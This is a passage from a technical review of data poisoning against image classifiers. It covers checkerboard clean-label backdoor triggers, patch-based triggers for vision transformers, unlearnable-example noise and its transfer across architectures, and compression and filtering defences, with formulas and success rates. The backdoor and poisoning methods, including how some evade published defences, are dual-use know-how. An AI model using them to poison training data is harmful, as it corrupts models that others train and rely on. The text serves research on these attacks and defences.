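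To calculate this exactly, the attacker would need $\Sigma$, and therefore the data. Yang and colleagues substitute a general fact about photographs, that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. They also restrict the pattern to changes in brightness, with the same change in red, green and blue. Let $g_i$ be the pattern's value at pixel $i$, between −1 and 1. The problem becomes

$$\max_g\;\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2$$

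where the first sum runs over all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are any positive constants. The first term rewards differences between neighbours, which are rare in natural images. The second rewards using the full strength everywhere.

A 2 by 2 grid of pixels has four such pairs. In a checkerboard, with 1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row, all four pairs differ by 2, so the squared differences add up to $4+4+4+4=16$. With horizontal stripes, 1 and 1 above −1 and −1, only the two vertical pairs differ, and the sum is 8. If all four pixels are 1, the sum is 0. The second term is $4\beta$ in every case, so it doesn't affect their order.

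The proof for larger images uses the same idea. Two values between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so each pair of neighbouring pixels can contribute at most 4. A checkerboard reaches this limit for every pair because its neighbouring pixels always have opposite values. Only the checkerboard and its negative reach it for every pair, since any pattern that does so must alternate from each pixel to the next.

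To poison the data, the attacker picks images of the target class at random, adds $\alpha$ to every value on the "white" pixels, subtracts it on the "black" ones, and clips the results to the permitted range. This takes less than a tenth of a second. Other researchers had already used checkerboards as triggers with false labels, but they chose the patterns by hand.

The derivation finds the most distinctive pattern under its assumptions but, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't establish whether a network learns it. They tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with eight patterns, each applied to 20 images with a bound of 10. The middle column below, calculated for a 32-by-32 grid, gives the share of neighbouring pairs with opposite signs, which determines the score in the formula.

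| Pattern | Pairs with opposite signs | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel checkerboard | 100% | 95.72 |
| Vertical stripes | 50% | 84.01 |
| Horizontal stripes | 50% | 58.44 |
| Checkerboard of 2-by-2 blocks | 48% | 33.93 |
| Random signs | about 50% | 4.15 |

The formula identifies the most effective pattern but is a poor guide to how well the others work. Four patterns have almost the same score, but their success rates range from 4% to 84%. Random signs likely failed in part because of augmentation, which also defeated pixel-by-pixel random noise in unlearnable examples. A checkerboard shifted by one pixel, by contrast, is still a checkerboard with its signs reversed.

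Restricting the pattern to brightness changes was also essential. When Yang and colleagues estimated $\Sigma$ from the training images and optimised the pattern freely in all three colours, only 10.23% of attacks succeeded. When they used the same estimate but allowed only brightness changes, 93.48% succeeded, and the pattern looked much like a checkerboard. By the original criterion, the freer search should have done at least as well, so statistical distinctiveness alone does not make a good trigger.

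### Success on convolutional networks and transformers

The checkerboard doesn't depend on a surrogate, so it isn't tailored to any one architecture. Yang and colleagues trained six kinds of network from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 20 poisoned images and a bound of 10. CCT is a compact transformer that starts with convolutions. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Success with the trigger doubled at test time |
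|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.55 | 95.72 | 99.99 |
| VGG16 | 93.06 | 92.13 | 99.94 |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.67 | 89.09 | 98.76 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.53 | 98.83 | 99.99 |
| CCT | 88.35 | 50.23 | 89.26 |
| ViT-Small | 83.81 | 35.77 | 79.63 |

The attack poisons only 20 images, or 0.04% of the dataset. Its success varies much less between convolutional networks than it did with the single pixel, but is much lower on the transformers. Poisoning 100 images raised success to 76.06% on CCT and 53.58% on ViT-Small.

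Yang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is too small for transformers to learn either the ordinary task or the trigger as well as convolutional networks do. Networks with higher accuracy did tend to have higher attack success rates. The fine-tuning results also fit this explanation, because the gap between the two families almost disappeared when Yang and colleagues took three networks already trained on ImageNet and continued training all their parameters on 100 of its classes, with a bound of 16. The backdoor succeeded 82.13% of the time on ResNet-50, 84.51% on ConvNeXt-S (a newer convolutional network) and 79.21% on Swin-T (a transformer whose attention covers small windows).

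But the fine-tuning test required far more poisoned data. The attacker altered 520 images, which made up 0.4% of the dataset and 40% of the target class. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the same 100 classes, success fell from 83.76% to 59.23% when the number of altered images dropped from 520 to 460. The objection that a clean-label attacker must control much of one class therefore still has some force for large images, but it has almost none for CIFAR-10, where a single poisoned image gave a success rate of 74.41%. That result is surprising and deserves independent replication. The trigger pattern alone does not explain it, because a network trained on clean data gave the attacker's label to only 5.20% of images with the trigger.

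### Comparison with the earlier attacks

In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues ran the earlier attacks with the same 20 images and bound of 10. Most failed completely. The checkerboard works well at that budget, but several of the other methods were designed for far larger ones. An appendix compares the attacks at 500 images, using each earlier method's published settings and a bound of 16 for the checkerboard. The figures are success rates in per cent on CIFAR-10.

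| Attack | 20 images, bound of 10 | 500 images, published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 0.57 | 23.12 |
| Barni and colleagues | 0.36 | 92.5 |
| Sleeper Agent | 0.70 | 61.3 |
| *Narcissus* | 0.53 | 50.1 |
| COMBAT | 6.08 | 92.18 |
| Checkerboard | 95.72 | 100 |

With 500 images, or a tenth of the class, the simple wave does almost as well as the best of the others. The checkerboard's main advantage is that it needs fewer images. Sleeper Agent's figures cover only images of its source class, so they are not strictly comparable.

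The low figures for some earlier attacks are hard to reconcile with the original papers. *Narcissus* reports high effectiveness at a budget equivalent to 25 images, but in this comparison its success rate was only 50.1% with 500. Different test conditions may explain some of the gap, such as the stronger trigger *Narcissus* uses at test time. But Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of only 0.97% with 20 images, even with the trigger at one and a half times its training strength. Until someone else repeats the comparison, the checkerboard's success rates are more reliable than its lead over other methods.

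The lead also depends on the dataset. On the 100 ImageNet classes, with 520 poisoned images, COMBAT succeeded 57.68% of the time and the checkerboard 83.76%. BAAT, which edits visible attributes of the pictured objects and has no bound on pixel changes, reached 93.40%.

### What filtering and compression do to the checkerboard

A checkerboard is the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, so anything that removes fine detail should weaken it. A 3 by 3 average centred on a raised pixel covers five raised pixels and four lowered ones, which leaves a ninth of the trigger, or about one brightness level with a bound of 10. A Gaussian blur with $\sigma=1$ over the same nine pixels gives more weight to those nearer the centre, and the raised and lowered values cancel almost exactly, leaving about 1% of the trigger.

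The table's second column gives the share of the pixel checkerboard that remains, calculated this way from the filter weights. The other columns give Yang and colleagues' success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with the trigger equally strong in training and testing.

| Processing | Pixel checkerboard remaining | Pixel checkerboard, 20 images | 2-by-2 blocks, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, σ = 0.5 | 33% | 95.97 | 43.50 |
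| Average over 3 by 3 pixels | 11% | 65.07 | 23.92 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 8% | 0.85 | 51.31 |
| Average over 5 by 5 pixels | 4% | 1.18 | 15.30 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | 1% | 0.67 | 70.84 |
| JPEG, quality 95 | – | 44.77 | 52.81 |
| JPEG, quality 85 | – | 0.64 | 47.54 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | – | 0.80 | 23.87 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | – | 0.85 | 3.10 |

The backdoor survives until only about a tenth of the pattern is left, then fails abruptly. JPEG compression at a quality of 85 or lower defeats it, and doubling the trigger at test time doesn't help. These settings are common, and at a quality of 85 the network's accuracy on clean images was 92.41%, about two points below normal. On the ImageNet classes, the same compression kept the attack's success rate at or below 0.21%. The default checkerboard is therefore as fragile under ordinary image processing as the single pixel was expected to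 be.

An attacker who expects compression can use a coarser checkerboard of 2-by-2 blocks, as in the last column. It survives strong Gaussian blur and moderate compression much better than the finer one, and doubling the trigger at test time raises its success rate to 94.64% at a JPEG quality of 75. But Yang and colleagues also used more poisoned images with the coarser pattern, 100 instead of 20 on CIFAR-10 and 650 instead of 520 on the ImageNet classes, where 650 is half of the target class. The results therefore don't show how much the pattern and the extra images each contributed. Against a 3-by-3 average, which leaves a ninth of either pattern, the coarser one did worse despite the extra poisoned images.

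Removing the highest frequencies directly gave similar results. The discrete cosine transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. Deleting the finest 2 by 2 of these waves reduced the pixel checkerboard's success rate to 47.64%. Deleting the finest 4 by 4 reduced it to 1.18%, while the block version still succeeded 51.54% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also tested a defender who knows the pattern, measures how much checkerboard an image contains and subtracts that amount. The same kind of projection removes class-wise noise from unlearnable examples. They report that the attack still succeeded 50.04% of the time on CIFAR-10, and 89.19% with a stronger trigger. This is puzzling because adding the trigger raises the measured amount by exactly the trigger's strength, so the subtraction should return the same image with or without the trigger, and the trigger should have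 no effect. The calculation is exact only if no pixel values are cut off at black or white. Cut-offs leave traces of the pattern in very dark and very bright areas, and a stronger trigger would leave more, but it is not obvious that these traces are enough to explain a 50% success rate.

The 19 published defences that Yang and colleagues tested did poorly. One of them, Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers among the features of a class, found none of the 20 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 15% of the clean ones. FREAK, which looks for unusual frequencies in images at test time, did better, catching 49.05% of triggered images while flagging 13.86% of clean ones. Saving the images as ordinary JPEGs worked where these more elaborate methods failed, which is a little odd. Many of the defences search for a distinct group of poisoned images or a small, localised trigger, and this attack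 provides neither because its pattern is faint and covers the whole of each of the 20 images.

### A trigger designed for transformers

The checkerboard's derivation does not account for how a transformer divides an image. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) designed a trigger around the transformer's 16-by-16-pixel patches. They first trained networks on a trigger in one position and tested it in every other position. In a small convolutional network, the trigger failed when moved by a few pixels, and its average success rate over all positions was about 10%. In a vision transformer, a faint trigger learned in the central patch had an average success rate of 79.76% over all 196 patches, and a trigger that replaced the whole patch reached 99.30%. Deng and Zhou had found similar behaviour when they moved a white square from patch to patch.

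A faint trigger learned in the top left corner worked well only in the same row and column of patches. Alternating between two positions during training helped, as long as they weren't both corners. PASTA therefore places the trigger in one of nine positions. It mostly uses the five near the middle of the image or its quadrants, and uses a corner only a sixth of the time.

The method then alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the network. Both steps aim to make triggered images receive the attacker's label while keeping the network's attention much the same as on clean images. The trigger step also penalises the trigger's size. With a poison budget of 1% to 2%, Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 99.13% over all patches on four datasets. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 77.34% to 73.38%.

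Because the trigger works in any patch, the attacker can use several copies. On ten ImageNet classes, when patches were randomly removed from the test images, the attack's success rate was 38.2% with one copy and 92.6% with ten. A defence that covers the patch receiving the most attention reduced success to 57.4% with one copy and didn't work at all against ten. The visibility measurements apply to a single copy, and ten would be easier to see.

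PASTA is a much less demanding test of data poisoning than the checkerboard. Its poisoned images have false labels, and the attacker trains the network and publishes it for others to download. The trigger and the network adapt to each other during training, so the results don't show that the same images would plant a backdoor in a transformer that someone else trains.

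## Why a perturbation works on an architecture it was not made for

Single pixels, autoregressive noise and checkerboards can be made without a surrogate network. Most other perturbations require one, and they work much better on some architectures than on others. For example, the images that gradient matching produced with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate worked far better on MobileNet-V2 than on VGG11. Researchers have tried to explain these differences by comparing the surrogate with the victim's network, and have looked for perturbations that depend less on any one network.

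### Comparing the gradients of two networks

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from evasion attacks on a finished network. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the image's pixel values, and $\hat g$ the same gradient for the surrogate. The attacker may change the image by a total distance $\varepsilon$, measured here as the square root of the summed squared changes. For the surrogate, the best change is $\varepsilon\hat g/\|\hat g\|$. If the victim's loss is roughly linear over such a short distance, the change raises it by

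$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|}=\varepsilon\,S\,R,\qquad S=\|g\|,\qquad R=\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|\,\|g\|}$$

$S$ is the size of the victim's input gradient, and $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Suppose $g=(6,8)$, which has length 10, and $\hat g$ points along $(1,0)$. The cosine is 0.6, so a change of size 0.1 raises the victim's loss by 0.6. An attacker who knew the victim's gradient could raise it by 1 with a change of the same size.

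A third quantity describes the surrogate alone. $V$ is the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attack point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on different samples of similar data:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\ell^{\,2}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\ell\,\big]^2$$

If $V$ is large, the perturbation may exploit an accident of one training run that no other network shares.

For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues keep the three definitions but replace the loss on the altered image with the loss on clean validation images. The gradient then measures how a change to a training image affects the finished model, so computing it requires differentiating through the whole of training. Gradient matching, by contrast, aligns two gradients with respect to the parameters of a single network.

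The poisoning experiments were small. The main task was to tell handwritten eights from nines with 500 training images, and the attacker added up to 125 poisoned ones. The surrogates were support vector machines (which look for the widest gap between two classes), logistic regression and ridge regression. Neural networks and random forests were only victims, because Demontis and colleagues considered efficient availability poisoning of neural networks an open problem.

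On the digits, gradient alignment correlated with how well the poison transferred. The best surrogates usually had the same strength of regularisation (the penalty for complexity) as the victim. In evasion, by contrast, simpler surrogates were better regardless of the victim. Variability mattered less for poisoning, and among support vector machines, poison made on the more variable surrogates even transferred better. In a second task, with photographs of faces, simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly.

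Two results limit what the theory can explain. First, poison made on a surrogate sometimes did more harm than poison made on the victim itself, which the linear formula rules out. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother surrogate helps the attacker find a better solution. Second, neural networks resisted poison from simple linear surrogates fairly well, perhaps because they could fit the poisoned images without changing their other decisions. The theory therefore has the least support for deep networks, which most poisoning research is about.

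### Infinitely wide networks as surrogates

Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, replaced the single surrogate with the average of infinitely many. The wider a network is, the more closely its output follows a linear function of its parameters during training. In the limit of infinite width, a fixed function $k(x,x')$, the neural tangent kernel, describes how strongly a training step on one image affects the output for another. After training for time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$, the average prediction for the validation images is

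$$f_t=K_{VD}\,K_{DD}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K_{DD}t}\big)Y$$

$K_{DD}$ holds the values of $k$ between all pairs of training images, $K_{VD}$ those between validation and training images, and $Y$ the training labels. With a single training image $x$ and label 1, the prediction for a validation image $v$ reduces to

$$f_t=\frac{k(v,x)}{k(x,x)}\big(1-e^{-\eta k(x,x)t}\big)$$

If $k(x,x)=1$, $\eta t=1$ and $k(v,x)=0.8$, the prediction is $0.8\times0.632\approx0.51$. If a perturbation of $x$ lowers $k(v,x)$ to 0.2 and leaves $k(x,x)$ unchanged, the prediction falls to 0.13, so the network no longer learns much about $v$ from the training image.

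The formula replaces the inner training problem, so the attacker can compute how each training pixel affects the validation loss without training anything. Yuan and Wu repeat this calculation ten times, each time moving every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss and cutting back any change that exceeds the bound. A matrix for all of CIFAR-10 would be too large, so they divide the images into groups of 4,000, and the computation takes about five hours. The perturbations evidently do their damage together, because the attack is much weaker with small groups. With one choice of settings, a ResNet-18 kept 80.34% accuracy with groups of 100 and 39.68% with groups of 4,000.

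They used two surrogates. One represents fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole image, and the other represents small convolutional networks. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four victims on clean CIFAR-10 images, with a bound of 8. Deep Confuse, an earlier method, trains a network to generate the noise, here against a small convolutional network.

| Victim | Clean training data | Deep Confuse | Wide fully connected surrogate | Wide convolutional surrogate |
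|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 49.57 | 32.59 | 20.63 | 25.20 |
| Small convolutional network | 78.12 | 44.84 | 36.05 | 40.52 |
| ResNet-18 | 91.92 | 41.10 | 36.53 | 33.29 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.71 | 54.99 | 42.59 | 37.79 |

The last two columns show the best result over several values of $t$, so they slightly overstate how well the attack works when the attacker doesn't know the victim and cannot pick the best $t$ for it. Small values tended to work better on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and large ones on fully connected networks. With $t$ set to infinity, the attack hardly worked on most victims, because real training stops long before the perturbations would take effect. Small values of $t$ also give coarser patterns, which fits the finding that networks learn coarse patterns first.

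Yuan and Wu give two reasons for the transfer. The first is that infinitely wide networks can approximate any function, so a perturbation made against their average should work on any victim. This argument is weak, because a network that can represent the same function as a ResNet won't necessarily learn that function from the same images. The second is that wider networks have a smoother loss, which leads the attacker to perturbations that don't depend on one network's irregularities. Measurements of curvature in networks of increasing width support this second reason, which also agrees with Demontis and colleagues' explanation of why a perturbation made on a surrogate can work better than one made on the victim.

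The neural tangent generalization attack was an early success, but Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) report in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* that several newer attacks of the same type protect data better.

### Tying the noise to the label

If victims learn the noise as a shortcut, how clearly it indicates the label should matter more than which network produced it. In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested how far error-minimising noise depends on the image it was made for. When they swapped the perturbations among CIFAR-10 images of the same class, the victim's accuracy rose from 15.88% to 30.74%. Yu and colleagues' patches of random values, which are unrelated to the images, lost none of their effect.

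Ren and colleagues therefore added a term to the optimisation that rewards separation between classes. Let $c_k$ be the average perturbation of class $k$, $\sigma_k$ the average distance of that class's perturbations from $c_k$, and $d_{ij}$ the distance between $c_i$ and $c_j$. For $M$ classes, the attacker minimises

$$L_S=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{ij}}$$

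The ratio is computed from the perturbations alone, without the images. If two classes have centres 4 units apart and perturbations that lie 1 unit from their own class's centre on average, the ratio is $(1+1)/4=0.5$. Halving both averages or doubling the distance between the centres lowers it to 0.25.

They combined this term with the loss of contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to give similar features to two augmented copies of the same image. The perturbations lower both losses. Ordinary error-minimising noise had almost no effect on a network trained by contrastive learning, which reached 89.79% accuracy, compared with 90.04% on clean data. The combined noise reduced that accuracy to 52.38%, and a network trained with ordinary supervision still reached only 10.67%.

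The noise also worked on other images. When Ren and colleagues computed noise on CIFAR-10 and added it to the house numbers of SVHN, accuracy was between 9.8% and 11.3%, depending on the contrastive method. With error-minimising noise transferred in the same way, accuracy was 27.59%. For datasets with more classes or images, they created additional perturbations by averaging existing ones.

This is good evidence that noise can be independent of the image, but only indirect evidence about architectures. The perturbations came from a ResNet-18, and the main experiments vary the data and the training method, not the network. Separation alone doesn't guarantee transfer, since VGG-19 and EfficientNet still learned well from images with one random pattern per class. The method probably also makes the noise easier to remove, because it makes each class's perturbations more like class-wise noise.

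### What the Bayes-error guarantee covers

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, looked for a property of the data that would limit every classifier. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given distribution of images and labels:

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)\Big]$$

If 70% of images that look exactly like $x$ are cats and 30% are dogs, even the best possible classifier is wrong about them 30% of the time.

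Real datasets don't contain several labels for the same image, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the probabilities from similar images. For each image $x_i$,

$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=c}s_{ij}}{\sum_{j\neq i}s_{ij}},\qquad s_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|m(x_i)-m(x_j)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $m(x)$ is the feature vector that a ResNet-18 computes. Suppose the images near $x_i$ are two cats with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 and a dog with 0.2. The estimated probability of "cat" is 0.8, so $x_i$ contributes 0.2 to the error. If a perturbation changes the similarities to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the contribution rises to 0.5. The method adjusts all the images by gradient ascent, with a bound of 8, to make the average contribution as large as possible.

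On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453, and the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from about 95% to 28.12%. The noise transferred well to other convolutional networks, with accuracies of 25.89% for DenseNet-121, 29.86% for ResNet-34, 30.54% for MobileNetV2 and 18.14% for VGG-19.

The new noise is most useful in practice when poisoned images are mixed with clean ones. A network trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise raised this to 92.51%, while adding it with the new noise lowered it to 69.68%. Like autoregressive noise, the new noise can make a partly clean dataset worse for training than the clean part alone.

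The proof covers much less than the title suggests. The theorem states that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error of the altered images will not be lower than before. It doesn't guarantee any particular increase, and it doesn't concern accuracy on clean test images. Even a true Bayes error of 0.2453 would allow a classifier to label about 75% of the altered images correctly, so it can't explain why the victim labelled only 28% of clean ones correctly.

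The estimate is also unlikely to be close to the truth. People can still recognise the altered photographs, so a classifier that makes few errors on them exists. The perturbation increases the overlap in the features of one ResNet-18, and another network computes different features. Zhang and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true value as the number of images $n$ grows, but the error bound includes a term proportional to $1/(\sqrt n\,\sigma^{d/2})$ for $d$ features. With a ResNet-18's usual 512 features, $\sigma=0.5$ and 50,000 images, that fraction is about $5\times10^{74}$. A larger $\sigma$ shrinks this term but increases the other, which grows with $\sigma^2$. The proof of the theorem also treats the objective as smooth, although taking the maximum over classes creates kinks. The transfer to other architectures is therefore an experimental result and doesn't follow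 from the guarantee.

### Networks that generate the noise

All these methods compute noise for a fixed set of images. Someone who keeps publishing photographs would rather train a network once and use it to generate a perturbation for any image. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) trains such a generator against a ResNet-18 classifier and finds that a generator trained on part of a dataset also works on the rest.

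The Versatile Transferable Generator, which Li, Cai and colleagues, in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is meant to carry over to new classes, image styles, resolutions and architectures as well. Its training combines several steps:

1. An augmentation module turns the source images into unfamiliar variants, so that the generator doesn't adapt to one kind of picture.
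2. The generator computes a perturbation $\delta$ for each image. A penalty of $\max(0,\|\delta\|_\infty-\varepsilon)$ discourages any change beyond the bound.
3. A surrogate classifier learns from the perturbed images and their augmented versions. The generator adjusts its perturbations to lower the same classification loss, as with error-minimising noise.
4. A further loss pulls each perturbation towards its own label.

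For a batch of $B$ images and $K$ classes, the loss in the last step is

$$L_{PLC}=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(S_{i,y_i})}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(S_{i,k})}$$

where $S_{i,k}$ is the similarity between the encoded perturbation of image $i$ and the encoded label $k$. With two classes and similarities of 2 for the correct label and 0 for the other, the loss is about 0.13. If both similarities are equal, it is 0.69. Like Ren and colleagues' separation term, this loss ties the noise to the label directly.

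Li and colleagues report that victim models fell to random guessing on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, or about 10% accuracy with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. This also happened when the generator had been trained on a dataset with different classes, which is a little surprising because the generator had never seen labels for the new classes. Presumably it gives similar images similar noise, consistently enough for the noise to act as a shortcut. The noise also transferred between images of 32 by 32 and 224 by 224 pixels, and to other architectures.

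The training procedure explains the transfer to new images better than the transfer to new architectures, because the augmentation varies the images but the generator still learns from a single surrogate classifier. Deep Confuse also used a generator, and it left DenseNet-121 with 54.99% accuracy. If the new generator does better across architectures, this is probably because of the stronger link between noise and label. *MUGEN* (2026) notes that recent generators of this kind rely on text descriptions of the classes during optimisation.

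### Evidence from attacks on finished networks

Researchers have studied the transfer of evasion attacks far more than the transfer of poisoning. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared over a hundred transferable evasion attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They usually computed the perturbations on a ResNet-50, with a bound of 16, for 1,000 ImageNet-type images. The figures below are the percentages of altered images that each network misclassified. ViT and Swin are transformers.

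| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| GRA, a refined gradient method | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 |

A perturbation made with ten gradient steps without momentum fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers worse than one made with a single step. The extra steps fit the perturbation to details specific to the surrogate, much as *MetaPoison*'s images overfitted when they were made using a single network. Adding momentum, which averages the direction over successive steps, restores the lost transferability.

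These percentages don't predict how well poisoning works, because a poisoned network trains on the perturbation and can learn to respond to it, while an evasion attack needs a finished network that already responds. The checkerboard, for example, rarely fooled a network trained on clean data but nearly always fooled one trained on 20 poisoned images. Turner and colleagues' noise also strengthened their backdoor between two architectures where evasion attacks transfer poorly.

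The difference can also make poisoning harder, because a targeted poisoning attack's effect has to last until the end of training, while an evasion attack only has to succeed once on fixed parameters.

### Where transfer breaks down

The gap between convolutional networks and transformers appears in both kinds of attack. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' comparison, noise optimised on a ResNet-18 did less harm to a vision transformer than to convolutional networks. Transformers can still learn shortcuts, since autoregressive noise and single altered pixels both worked well on them. The ResNet-18 noise apparently contains patterns that convolutional filters pick up more readily than a transformer does.

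Training matters as well as architecture, since the checkerboard's disadvantage on transformers almost disappeared when the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compute the same kind of noise on both families and test each version on both, with equally accurate victims. The tests by Yuan and Wu and by Zhang and colleagues do not settle this because their victims were all convolutional or fully connected. Yuan and Wu note that kernels also exist for networks with attention, but left those for later work.

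Yuan and Wu's attack was weaker on larger images. On photographs of bulbuls and jellyfish from ImageNet, it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 only from 99.80% to 76.40%, even with a bound of about 25 levels out of 255. Guessing between two classes gives 50%, so the network kept just over half of its advantage over chance, compared with 28% on CIFAR-10. Image size is probably not the main reason, because a single pixel per class was enough at 224 by 224. Three other things could have weakened the attack: the training set had only 2,600 images, Yuan and Wu perturbed them in groups of 1,000, and their convolutional surrogate had just two convolutional layers.

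Transfer can also be much better in one direction than in the other. *MetaPoison*'s images, for example, transferred much better from ResNet-20 to VGG-13 than from VGG-13 to ResNet-20. Gradient alignment alone can't explain this, because the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions. In Demontis and colleagues' formula, the difference would have to come from the size of the victim's gradients, and the variability of the surrogate's loss could add to the difference. Nobody has measured either quantity for this pair, and Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes between different learning algorithms.

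The surrogate most similar to the victim is not always the best. Perturbations made with Yuan and Wu's fully connected surrogate lowered the small convolutional network's accuracy to 36.05%, while those made with the convolutional surrogate, which had the victim's layout, lowered it only to 40.52%. Yuan and Wu believe the two surrogates behave alike at infinite width because the convolutional one doesn't average its features over the whole image before classifying. That would explain similar results, but not why the less similar surrogate did better.

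## Surviving compression, resizing, filtering and purification

A perturbation that transfers between architectures is still useless to the attacker if preprocessing removes it before training starts. Websites recompress uploaded pictures, and anyone who collects pictures may resize, filter or clean them. Alberti and colleagues expected such processing to undo their single-pixel perturbation, and ordinary JPEG compression did undo the pixel checkerboard. Most later tests concern availability poisoning, where the result is easy to measure. If a network trained on the processed images does well on clean test images, the processing has removed the poison.

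### What each operation removes

JPEG compression separates an image into brightness and colour and cuts it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a sum of 64 waves, from broad to fine, and the strength of each wave is called a coefficient. It divides each coefficient by a step size set for that wave and rounds the result to a whole number. Opening the file multiplies that number by the step size again. The steps are generally larger for fine waves because people hardly notice fine detail.

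At a quality setting of 75, the usual step for the finest brightness wave is 50. If the photograph contributes 3 to that coefficient and the perturbation adds 20, $23/50=0.46$ rounds to 0, and both are lost. One of the broadest waves has a step of only 6. If the photograph contributes 100 there, $100/6\approx16.7$ rounds to 17, which decodes to 102. Adding the same perturbation gives $120/6=20$, which decodes to 120, so 18 of the 20 units survive. At a quality setting of 10, that wave's step is 55, and both 100 and 120 decode to 110, so the perturbation is lost.

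Moderate settings therefore mostly damage fine, high-frequency perturbations. *I2V-DETACH* (2026), a method for protecting pictures from video generators, also notes this.

Shrinking or blurring an image averages neighbouring pixels. If each 2-by-2 square becomes one pixel, a single pixel that differed by 200 leaves a difference of 50, and a pixel checkerboard cancels out. A pattern of 8-by-8 patches comes through almost unchanged. A median filter removes isolated values but has little effect inside large patches. A network may still learn the pattern after either kind of filtering, because a fainter pattern that is the same in every image of a class can remain a good shortcut for recognising that class.

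Grayscale conversion replaces a pixel's three colour values with $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$. A perturbation that adds 8 to red and subtracts 4 from green changes this sum by only 0.04. But if the blue value drops from 250 to 0, as in the 2018 attack, the sum still falls by 28.5, so grayscale conversion would weaken that attack without removing it.

### Simple compression against twelve kinds of noise

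*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested preprocessing that needs little compute, mainly grayscale conversion and JPEG compression at quality 10, against twelve availability poisoning methods. It restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average, about 38 percentage points higher than the best earlier preprocessing.

*The Devil's Advocate* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2023) compared the same two operations with blurring and with its own method, AVATAR. The table gives the percentage of clean CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly after training on the processed images, averaged over five runs. The robust error-minimising noise comes from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* and is meant to withstand adversarial training. The random patches come from *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*.

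| Training images | Unprocessed | Median filter | Grayscale | JPEG | AVATAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.50 | 85.83 | 92.89 | 84.99 | 90.16 |
| Deep Confuse | 15.75 | 15.14 | 83.30 | 82.87 | 89.43 |
| Neural tangent | 11.49 | 28.43 | 63.21 | 79.26 | 87.95 |
| Error-minimising | 24.85 | 26.97 | 92.09 | 84.65 | 90.95 |
| Robust error-minimising | 20.50 | 23.32 | 75.84 | 83.66 | 88.49 |
| Class-targeted error-maximising | 7.86 | 57.16 | 9.57 | 83.44 | 90.71 |
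| Random patches | 10.82 | 17.50 | 57.13 | 69.03 | 85.69 |
| Autoregressive | 12.09 | 14.97 | 35.88 | 85.03 | 91.57 |

Grayscale conversion removed nearly all the effect of error-minimising noise but almost none of the effect of error-maximising noise. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* attributes this difference to the surrogate, the network the poisoner uses to make the noise. Error-minimising noise comes from a barely trained surrogate, which produces broad, colourful patterns. Error-maximising noise comes from a fully trained one, which produces finer detail that JPEG compression removes.

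JPEG was the safer choice for a victim who doesn't know which noise the images contain, but it lowered accuracy on clean data by almost ten points. Models trained on most of the compressed poisoned sets were about as accurate as those trained on the compressed clean set, so the remaining loss came mainly from JPEG itself. The random patches were the main exception, at 69.03%.

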